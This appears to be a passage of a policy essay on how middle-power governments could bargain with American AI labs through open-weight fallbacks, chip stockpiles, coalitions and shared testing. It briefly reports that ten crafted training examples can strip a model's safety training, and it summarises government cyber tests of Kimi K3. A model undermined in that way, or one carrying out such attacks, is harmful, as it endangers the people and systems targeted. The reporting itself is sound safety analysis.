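Buying from two American labs protects a country from either lab's decisions but not from the US government, which restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026. Buying the same model through a second cloud company helps even less, because it adds only another route to the same supplier, as Nord Stream did for buyers of Russian gas. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers of the major cloud platforms lost Anthropic's models at the same time as everyone else, because the order applied to the lab.

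Woodward and Rogoyski recommend having at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and an open-weight fallback, ideally running in domestic data centres. Organisations should also practise switching between them. In a June 2026 memorandum, the US government similarly told its national security agencies to use commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers. Leicht adds that governments should keep the software around a model independent of any one lab, which would make switching faster.

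A second American lab is more useful to a government that wants to enforce a safety condition. If one lab refused an inspection and another accepted it, customers could move to the second, and Washington might object less because an American company would gain the business.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

The latest estimates put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. Kimi K3.1 Pro's estimated lag in general ability is 93 days, but the lag is longer for hacking skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models in July 2026, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A later estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October, was six to seven months.

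It is not clear that the gap is closing. AISI found that it had narrowed for hacking, but Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap in general ability was about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Rankings can also change within weeks. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when the model launched in October, it ranked behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on one independent index and cost half as much. By 3 December a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, was well ahead on the index Raschka uses, with 368 points to Kimi's 337.

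Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so future releases depend partly on Beijing. In July 2026, The Straits Times reported that officials had discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). In a speech the same month, Xi Jinping called for both openness and control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

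On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not remote access through an interface. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for open release and overseas licensing within days, so the proposal is not a ban.

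However, a country seeking insurance would want the opposite exemption. Beijing would exempt remote access, which it could restrict later, but would supervise transfers of the models themselves. Those transfers are better insurance because Beijing cannot undo them, and new rules would not affect copies that foreigners already have.

The United States could also restrict this fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski describe reports in July that it was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies publicly defended open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied on the other side. If the United States pressed its allies to adopt such restrictions, the same government could cut them off from both closed and open models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to keep lawfully obtained copies at home instead of relying on a hosting service.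 A country unwilling to use Chinese models could store Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, but Raschka found it was 177 days behind.

### Running models at home

The weights are useless without chips to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors for Kimi K3, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. They put the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 a chip, so 64 chips would cost about $2 million to $3 million. At those prices, $100 million would buy enough chips to run roughly 30 to 50 copies. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest spending an amount in that range, from tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, to serve government and critical infrastructure, but this would not replace all the AI that a large economy buys.

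Many countries would have to start from almost nothing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a survey that found only 30 countries had public cloud sites offering the graphics processors that AI models run on. The others can run smaller models on ordinary servers, but doing so means falling further behind.

Domestic data centres also depend on foreign chips. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, according to Brookings. The US government would find it hard to take back installed chips, but it could block their replacements.

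Brookings suggests that middle powers jointly buy and hold strategic stockpiles of chips. Unlike oil, chips lose much of their value in storage, because better ones keep appearing. A government would probably do better to use them for research in normal times and plan in advance which essential services would get them in an emergency.

### Promises of access

A contract can require a lab to give notice before it withdraws a model, but the lab would still have to obey an export order. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to seek promises from the US government, including published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access fails. Just Security likewise calls for formal agreements among like-minded states to guarantee access, and says that none exist yet.

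Such promises may not last. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export rules that gave 18 close allies preferential treatment, and the Trump administration rescinded them in May, before their main obligations took effect. Woodward and Rogoyski also compare AI to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though it had been allied with the United States for decades.

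A guarantee of access also does little for a government that wants to enforce a safety condition, because the government itself would be keeping the model out. The guarantee would help only if it stopped Washington from retaliating by withholding other models.

### Training a model together

Estimates of the cost of a joint model range from about a billion dollars to several hundred billion because they cover different things. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion to train one frontier model in late 2027. A one-gigawatt data centre costs close to $40 billion. Brookings estimates that a credible joint programme for robotics and industrial AI, including energy, chips and deployment, would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but acknowledges that the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions.

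The EU's current plans are on that smaller scale. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings compares this with the more than $700 billion that five American companies were expected to invest in 2026.

A coalition would also have to keep paying for new models. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. If that continued, a coalition that spent $1 billion on one final training run would need $3.5 billion for the next model's a year later and about $12 billion the year after that. Woodward and Rogoyski think the growth in computing may be slowing, however.

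Matching an older model is much cheaper. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a coalition could match a 16-month-old frontier model with roughly a quarter of the computing power used to train it. But anyone can already download a model that is three months behind the frontier. A joint model would be worth its cost mainly if American and Chinese developers stopped releasing downloadable models, or if governments did not trust those models.

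Leicht suggests a more modest arrangement in which European allies share a company such as Mistral as their fallback. He warns them not to sustain it by making businesses and ministries use inferior AI. Lithuania kept its liquefied gas terminal running in a similar way, by requiring heat and power producers to buy liquefied gas. Those producers paid more for some of their fuel, but it worked as well as Gazprom's, whereas a weaker AI model would make its users worse at their work.

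### An energy agency for AI

Just Security models its proposed agreements on the International Energy Agency (IEA), but notes that many countries sell commodities, while a few companies control access to AI.

The IEA's rules for storing and sharing oil would therefore need adapting. Members could share computing capacity. They would not need to share stored models, because each could keep its own copy, and they could not share access to closed models after an order like the one in June. Instead of holding 90 days of oil imports, each member might have to hold enough chips to run its essential public services on a stored model. It might also have to replace that model at least twice a year and lend spare computing capacity to a member that lost its own.

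The United States helped found the IEA but might oppose an agency meant partly to protect countries from American decisions. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter telling members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain alliance, that they could not also join "duplicative initiatives" that conflicted with American expectations. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter.

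### Why a small gap makes a threat more credible

Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment call the gap between the best AI systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". They expect a country's best strategy to depend on this premium and on the speed of progress. In their "Chokepoint World" scenario, progress is fast and the premium is large, partly because labs have learned to stop rivals from training cheaper models on their outputs. The United States then has the means and motive to restrict the best systems. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* predicts lower stakes for many countries if open models remain competitive.

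The premium also affects whether a government would carry out a threat to exclude a lab. In the earlier example, the government gained 15 from enforcing a safety condition, lost 40 by going without the models and lost another 10 from retaliation. If a fallback replaces a share *f* of the models' value, the loss from going without them falls to 40(1 − *f*). Enforcement is then worthwhile if 15 is greater than 40(1 − *f*) + 10, so the fallback must replace more than 87.5% of the models' value. If the government expected no retaliation, the fallback would have to replace more than 62.5%.

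A stored fallback may not stay above that level for long. If it starts at 92.5% and loses one percentage point a month as closed models improve, enforcement stops being worthwhile after five months unless the government can get a newer fallback. A lab that expects this may wait until then.

The premium also varies between tasks. An education ministry might hardly notice the difference between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed model, while a cybersecurity agency facing a lag of six or seven months could have good reason to oppose a ban. A small premium also has a drawback for the government, because close competitors limit how much a lab can charge and therefore how much it would pay to stay.

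### When the fallback is less safe

A government that rejects a closed model over safety may end up relying on one with weaker safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July 2026.

Kimi K3 was much less capable than the best closed models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. It never developed an exploit that could run an attacker's own code on the target, while the most capable models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts.

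These results do not show which model would be more useful to a criminal. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the tests did not compare the products customers can buy. The simulated network also had no defenders. The tests covered Kimi K3, not the later K3.1 Pro.

Users can also weaken an open-weight model's safeguards. Gomes cites research in which ten specially written training examples were enough to compromise a model's safety training. The attack also worked on a closed model that customers could retrain, where it cost less than 20 cents, but the developer of a closed model can stop letting customers retrain it.

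The added danger depends on who uses the fallback. Criminals can download Kimi K3 whatever a government decides, so running it inside a ministry does little to help them. The ministry can also control who uses the model, keep logs and restrict what it can reach on the network. Having an open-weight model may also make the ministry safer. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's models. The risk is greater if millions of people move from a closely monitored chatbot to many small services that may not watch for misuse.

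An open-weight model used as a fallback must also meet the condition that the lab refused. A government can test such a model without its developer's help, so a rule requiring outside testing need not exclude it. But a rule requiring effective safeguards against misuse could, because no developer can guarantee them on every copy. Applying that rule to open-weight models could therefore remove the fallback that made the country's threat credible, while exempting them would make the country less safe and support the complaint that the rule targets American companies.

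A government could instead approve the model only on services that add their own filters, logging and limits on use. This would cover most users, since few can afford 64 AI processors. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent testing, including staff, would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. The government would have to approve the fallback before any dispute began, because a lab has little reason to fear being replaced by a model its customers are not yet allowed to use.

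## Would middle powers act together, and would they spend their bargaining power on safety?

A country with a fallback model loses less by excluding a lab, but the fallback does not make the country's market more valuable to the lab. A government that wants a major concession from a lab therefore needs partners.

### The arithmetic of a coalition

Suppose five countries want a lab to change how it trains its models, and the change would cost the lab 100 in worldwide profit. The lab earns 45 in country A, 35 in B, 25 in C, 20 in D and 15 in E. No country can get the change alone, because even A's market is worth less to the lab than the change would cost. Together the five markets are worth 140, so if all five threaten to exclude the lab and it believes them, it does better to comply.

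The lab then offers A a private deal, such as cheap access for its ministries, which costs the lab 20 and is worth 20 to A. The safety change would be worth only 12 to A. If A accepts and drops its condition, the other four markets are worth 95 to the lab, so it can refuse to make the change. A is better off by 8 than it would have been with the safety change, and the other four don't get the change they wanted.

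How much the lab would pay A to leave the group depends on what it expects the others to do. If the others would still exclude the lab, refusing would cost it 95 and complying would cost it 100, so A's departure would save it only 5 and would not be worth a payment of 20. If the others would give up, A's departure would save it 100. The lab therefore has little to gain from splitting a group whose members would carry out their threat anyway. But once A has left, the others have less reason to carry it out, because they would be giving up a useful product for a demand that has already failed.

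Small members might leave even if no one paid them to. If E left, the other markets would still be worth 125 and the lab would still comply, so E could get the safer model while avoiding a quarrel with Washington. C and D might each reason the same way, but if both left, the total would fall to 95. A sixth member worth 50 would raise the total to 190, and the group could then lose any one member and still get the lab to comply. But each member would also have less reason to take risks for a group that didn't need it.

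Even if every country outside the United States acted together, their power would be limited. Foreign customers provided about a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If its profits are split the same way, these countries could not make it accept a change that would cut its worldwide profit by more than a third.

### What holds a group together

A common authority is the strongest protection against private deals. The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models across the whole EU, so a lab cannot get an exemption by making a deal with one member state. The G7's cap on Russian oil prices had no common authority behind it, and the coalition split when the United States would not lower the cap.

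Members could also agree that any benefit a lab offers to one of them must go to all. In the example, giving all five countries a deal worth 20 would cost the lab 100, as much as complying.

Another method is to punish members that leave. If the other four restricted their AI trade with A and this made A lose 15, A would gain only 5 from the private deal, less than the 12 it gets by staying. This works only if the other members stay. If A expected some of them to leave too, and so expected to lose only 5 from the restrictions, the deal would be worth 15 and A would take it.

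### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system built around this kind of penalty. An International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards and certify countries that had put them into law and could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse AI products whose supply chains included an uncertified country. They might also stop selling chips and models to uncertified countries.

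A country would have to keep these trade restrictions in its own law to remain certified. Governments usually find it hard to punish a partner that breaks an agreement, because each would prefer another to bear the cost. Here, punishment would be automatic, and members would have to act together to prevent it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge the weakness in the example above, which is that if a few key markets left, others might follow.

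The standards would require licences for training runs of more than about 10^24 operations (a tenth of the EU's threshold), for companies that train large models, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The organisation could inspect companies for states too small to do it themselves. It is modelled partly on the bodies that set standards for aviation and shipping, and on the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. But Trager and colleagues note that the great powers' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation or nuclear energy.

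Anthropic can meet the conditions of the EU's AI Act itself, but if members certified countries instead of companies, it could not sell to them until the United States adopted the standards, however careful it was. American labs would then have a strong reason to lobby for regulation at home, but every dispute over a lab's safety would also become a dispute with the US government.

Trager and colleagues expected countries with advanced AI industries to help build the system, though they suggested starting with a smaller group and expanding it. If middle powers started without the United States, they would have to either ban American AI immediately or certify the United States even though it had not met the standards. The ban would also cover far more trade than it would have in 2023, because so many companies now use American models to write software.

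### A coalition against superintelligence

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have proposed a much harsher agreement. It aims to stop anyone from developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, until an international system exists to check that nobody is building it. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the system, and imports of AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research, members would jointly impose sanctions and embargoes, escalating to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence.

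The agreement would fix the penalty for each breach in advance, so a superpower would know what to expect. If it retaliated, it would hit all the members instead of only the one that acted first. Members would have no obligations until the signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, so early members would not face a superpower alone.

The population requirement would be harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have more than a quarter of the world's GDP but only about 9% of its people. They would need India to join, or several countries the size of Indonesia and Brazil, and most of these have shown little interest in confronting Washington over AI.

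Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, considers the proposal politically impossible, though he praises its honesty about what it would take to stop the superpowers. The proposed agreement gives members no way to back down and rewards any that defect. The record of American retaliation supports his view. Canada withdrew a tax on technology companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks, and this agreement could require a government to cut most of its trade with the United States. Governments might accept that loss if they believed superintelligence was about to kill their citizens, but few have said they believe this.

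### Shared tests

Common methods for testing models require much less of governments. If five countries each require a separate test that costs a lab 6 units, the lab pays 30. If they all accept the same thorough test, which costs 10, the lab pays a third as much and the governments get better evidence. Such a coalition works by making compliance cheaper, and no member gains much by leaving.

Middle powers already have institutions through which they could act together on AI safety. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the UK AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help. In April 2026, British technology secretary Liz Kendall promised to work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security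 and to publish guidance on evaluating models (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

In October, Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership. They agreed to share information about frontier risks, work together on technical standards, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

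These institutes still depend on the labs' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the British institute's access to models before release has been under threat. They can share methods and results, but a lab can still refuse to work with any of them. Schwab and colleagues describe a more hopeful view, that voluntary assessments may gradually become standards that customers expect and that work much like regulation. This could happen without a treaty if banks and insurers began asking for the test results.

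### What governments agreed in 2026

In a March 2026 report, Chatham House called international coordination on AI close to impossible under current conditions. The United States and China put national advantage first, while middle powers struggle to close a growing gap in capacity. Chatham House advised governments to prepare for an AI crisis that might change these conditions.

The June cut-off of Anthropic's models did not unite the countries it affected. At the G7 summit that month, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the US could lead one. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that some Canadian experts wanted Canada to lead a coalition of middle powers instead. The EU joined the American-led Pax Silica the same month. France had objected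 at first, which Brookings treats as a sign of division.

Governments backed opposite approaches to AI oversight in two September statements. Early in the month, ministers from the G20 group of large economies unanimously backed an American position against creating new AI regulators, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. China signed too, though European delegates had misgivings. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that on 22 September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. The EU, a G20 member, therefore supported both positions within a month.

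The September call is for outside testing, the second of the four levels of demand, to be compulsory. That is more than most of these governments require in their own laws. Each would still have to pass a law and decide what to do about a lab that refused.

In November, Canada, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and other countries signed a declaration on frontier AI along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026) describes the risks of frontier models as inherently global and beyond the control of any one state or company. It is a diplomatic statement without legal force. The labs' signatures make cooperation easier, but they suggest that the text contains nothing the companies strongly oppose.

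Britain could try to turn these statements into firmer commitments when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argues that Britain should help advance cooperation among middle powers. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) recommends using the G20 presidency to promote guardrails, but warns that these would need the United States and China.

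Britain's policy is unsettled. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover. Britain would be in an awkward position if it asked other countries to make testing compulsory while its own institute had no power to require developers to submit models.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models why both superpowers matter. To measure each country's advantage, it multiplies the rival's AI capability by the intensity of the rivalry and subtracts the result from the country's own capability. Suppose the intensity is 1, the United States has a capability of 100 and China has 90, so the American advantage is 10. A safety rule that lowers only American capability by 5 halves that advantage, but one that lowers both countries' capability by 5 leaves it unchanged. This suggests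 the United States would resist a limit on training much less if Chinese labs accepted it too, but middle powers have even less influence over those labs. The paper also recommends that democracies make access to their markets conditional on safety standards they can verify.

### Does outside pressure still work?

Leicht wrote his essay before the incidents of summer 2026 and addressed it to AI safety advocates rather than governments. His first premise is that pressure from middle powers no longer changes how American and Chinese labs develop AI.

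He applies this to market access conditions as well as direct rules on development. He argues that a lab cannot practically build a separate model for a large market, so a condition that affects the model in effect regulates how the lab develops it. He accepts that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is an effective way to implement the AI Act. But he expects it to fail if it becomes a real burden, because a lab would ask the US government for help. He also doubts that it adds enough to California's law to justify the effort.

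Leicht also thinks the conditions that let the EU export its data protection law are gone. Officials negotiated that law while few politicians were paying attention, and by the time opponents organised, companies had already rebuilt their systems. Now politicians everywhere care about AI, and Washington watches for foreign rules on its technology companies. He does not expect a Democratic administration to welcome European regulation of American AI either. He has even less hope for the United Nations, where campaigners have called for "red lines" on AI, because it cannot force a major power to accept them.

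The record since then supports his argument about burdensome demands more than his argument about easy ones. The EU has obtained information from the labs but has not publicly ordered any of them to change a model, so his prediction that enforcement would collapse once it became burdensome remains untested.

Political attention can also strengthen a government's position. Public anger made it easier for Malaysia and Indonesia to block Grok, and Australia announced its plan for a regulator after the Medicare breach. Ministers find it harder to abandon a rule when voters remember an incident, and a lab that knows this has more reason to believe the government's threat. This attention could also provoke Washington, so it helps most when meeting the demand would cost American companies little.

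### Does it damage the safety cause in America?

Leicht says American safety advocates often have to answer the charge that they want to import European ideas of regulation. Organisations that announce a plan to constrain the United States through foreign laws make this problem worse, and make it harder to pass ordinary laws and treaties that might have had the same effect without causing offence. He thinks American voters would rightly resent learning that campaigners were trying to regulate their economy from abroad.

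This is his political judgement, and he does not measure the damage. It seems right for plans like the one from Conjecture and ControlAI, which openly threaten the American economy. A foreign law requiring labs to report incidents, as California already does, is much harder to portray as an attack.

American politics has also changed since he wrote. The Commerce Department's June order and Amodei's November proposal show that safety rules now have powerful American supporters, who do not need foreign laws to make their case. This makes foreign pressure less likely to discredit such rules, but it also gives safety advocates abroad a good reason to avoid confrontations that would help the rules' American opponents.

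### Is leverage better spent on access and resilience?

Leicht's last premise is that resources are limited. A government that uses its influence in Washington to push for safety rules has less left for other purposes, and safety advocates who ask it to do so lose credibility at home. Advocates could instead help the government defend against misuse, protect workers' incomes, and plan for an economy in which American companies collect much of the revenue. He suggests funding defensive technology with money that Europe and East Asia are already spending on rearmament.

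He allows that a middle power that became strong by pursuing its own interests might one day affect how others, including the labs, develop AI. He also thinks some organisations should keep working on global rules, partly to preserve disagreement within the movement.

The Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety work, is offering about $10 million for research and projects on what middle powers can do, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. Its call for proposals covers both using leverage to make AI safer and helping the great powers coordinate. Middle powers could, for instance, evaluate models independently or act as neutral parties that check whether both sides are keeping an agreement. They would not have to threaten anyone, because they would be contributing expertise that the great powers need.

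Leicht advises the foundation, as do Trager and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The two camps therefore agree on more than the essay suggests. Both want middle powers to gain influence, and they differ mainly on whether to use it now to change how the labs behave.

This summer's incidents weaken Leicht's distinction between safety and national interest. He treats safety rules for labs as a burden that one country takes on for the benefit of the whole world. But in the Medicare breach, the failure occurred inside an American lab and the intrusion was in Australia, so better monitoring at the lab would have protected Australians directly. Defensive spending would have helped too, and an Australian government can order it on its own, so Leicht's advice to spend on defence is still sound, though incomplete.

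The two aims compete much less when the safety demand is small. Demanding incident notices would use little of a host's bargaining power, but demanding limits on training could use all of it.

### Access first, limits later

Forethought, a research organisation, has published a plan in which middle powers would first secure access to frontier AI so that they remain economically and militarily strong. They would then use that strength to demand that any superintelligence refuse to help the United States or China crush them. The plan would limit what the most powerful AI may be used for, but it would not directly make the AI less likely to cause accidents or escape control.

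To secure access, countries would host data centres, invest in the labs, adopt AI widely and support American foreign policy. They would also need an alternative, and Forethought thinks China is the only real one. If Washington refused them access, they would threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. A later measure would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise. Forethought acknowledges that the threat to supply China is far outside what governments would now consider.

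If a country widely adopts a lab's models, the lab would lose more by cutting the country off, but the country would also lose more by excluding the lab. The plan would therefore help protect governments from losing access while weakening any threat to refuse an unsafe model. The threat to turn to China would provoke the American officials whose goodwill the rest of the plan depends on.

The later demand would be even harder to meet. The promise would not be binding if the United States could retrain or replace the AI, so Americans would have to permanently give up the power to change it, along with much of their military and political control. Forethought concedes that this might seem insane to them. Inspecting a training run would not be enough to verify the promise, because other countries would also have to know that no combination of people and other AI systems could overpower the AI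 protecting them.

Some of its smaller requests are more practical. Middle powers could ask to see the rules for how AI behaves inside the US government, and argue that military AI should obey international law. These are mostly requests for disclosure. Forethought advises making such demands early, because the American advantage will grow.

### Which demands serve a government's own voters?

A government can defend a safety condition more easily if its own citizens receive most of the benefit.

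| Demand | Benefit at home | Who else benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt notice of incidents affecting the country | Time to secure ministries, hospitals and banks | Few others |
| Early access to models for security testing | Repairs to national systems before attackers find the flaws | Users of the same software |
| Safeguards against sexualised images of real people | Fewer victims | Users elsewhere, if the lab applies them worldwide |
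| Protection of models against theft | A lower risk of attack with a stolen model | Everyone, including the lab |
| Outside review before large training runs | A share of a lower global risk | Everyone |

Suppose a limit on training would prevent harm worth 3,000 units, spread evenly across the world's population. Australia has about 0.3% of that population, so Australians would gain about 10. If enforcing the limit cost Australia 30, its voters would be worse off, even though the world would gain 100 times what Australia spent. By contrast, an incident notice worth 10 to Australia would benefit the country at any cost below 10, even if it cared only about its own interests.

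*Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes the same problem among companies that use AI. Each pays the full cost of checking its own systems, while everyone learns from the results, so they all check too little. A coalition of governments reduces the problem because its members together take more of the benefit into account. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would together receive about 280 of the 3,000, which could justify a much larger sacrifice if they shared the cost.

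The harm might not be spread evenly, though. Leicht expects misuse to reach middle powers early, because their governments are less prepared and their citizens are rich enough to attract criminals. He uses this to argue for spending on defence, but it also means safer models could be worth more to these countries than their share of the world's population suggests.

Cybersecurity is probably the best subject for a joint demand. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger when they work together. Banks and hospitals in different countries often run the same software, so a warning to one government about a flaw is useful to the rest. The lab usually wants such flaws fixed too, and a country loses very little by sharing what it finds.

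Limits on training are the hardest demand to justify to voters, because most of the benefit would go to other countries and nobody would see the disasters they prevented. Slower AI development might still appeal to people who fear for their jobs. But if a government asked American companies to slow down to protect jobs at home, Washington could more easily justify treating the demand as protectionism.
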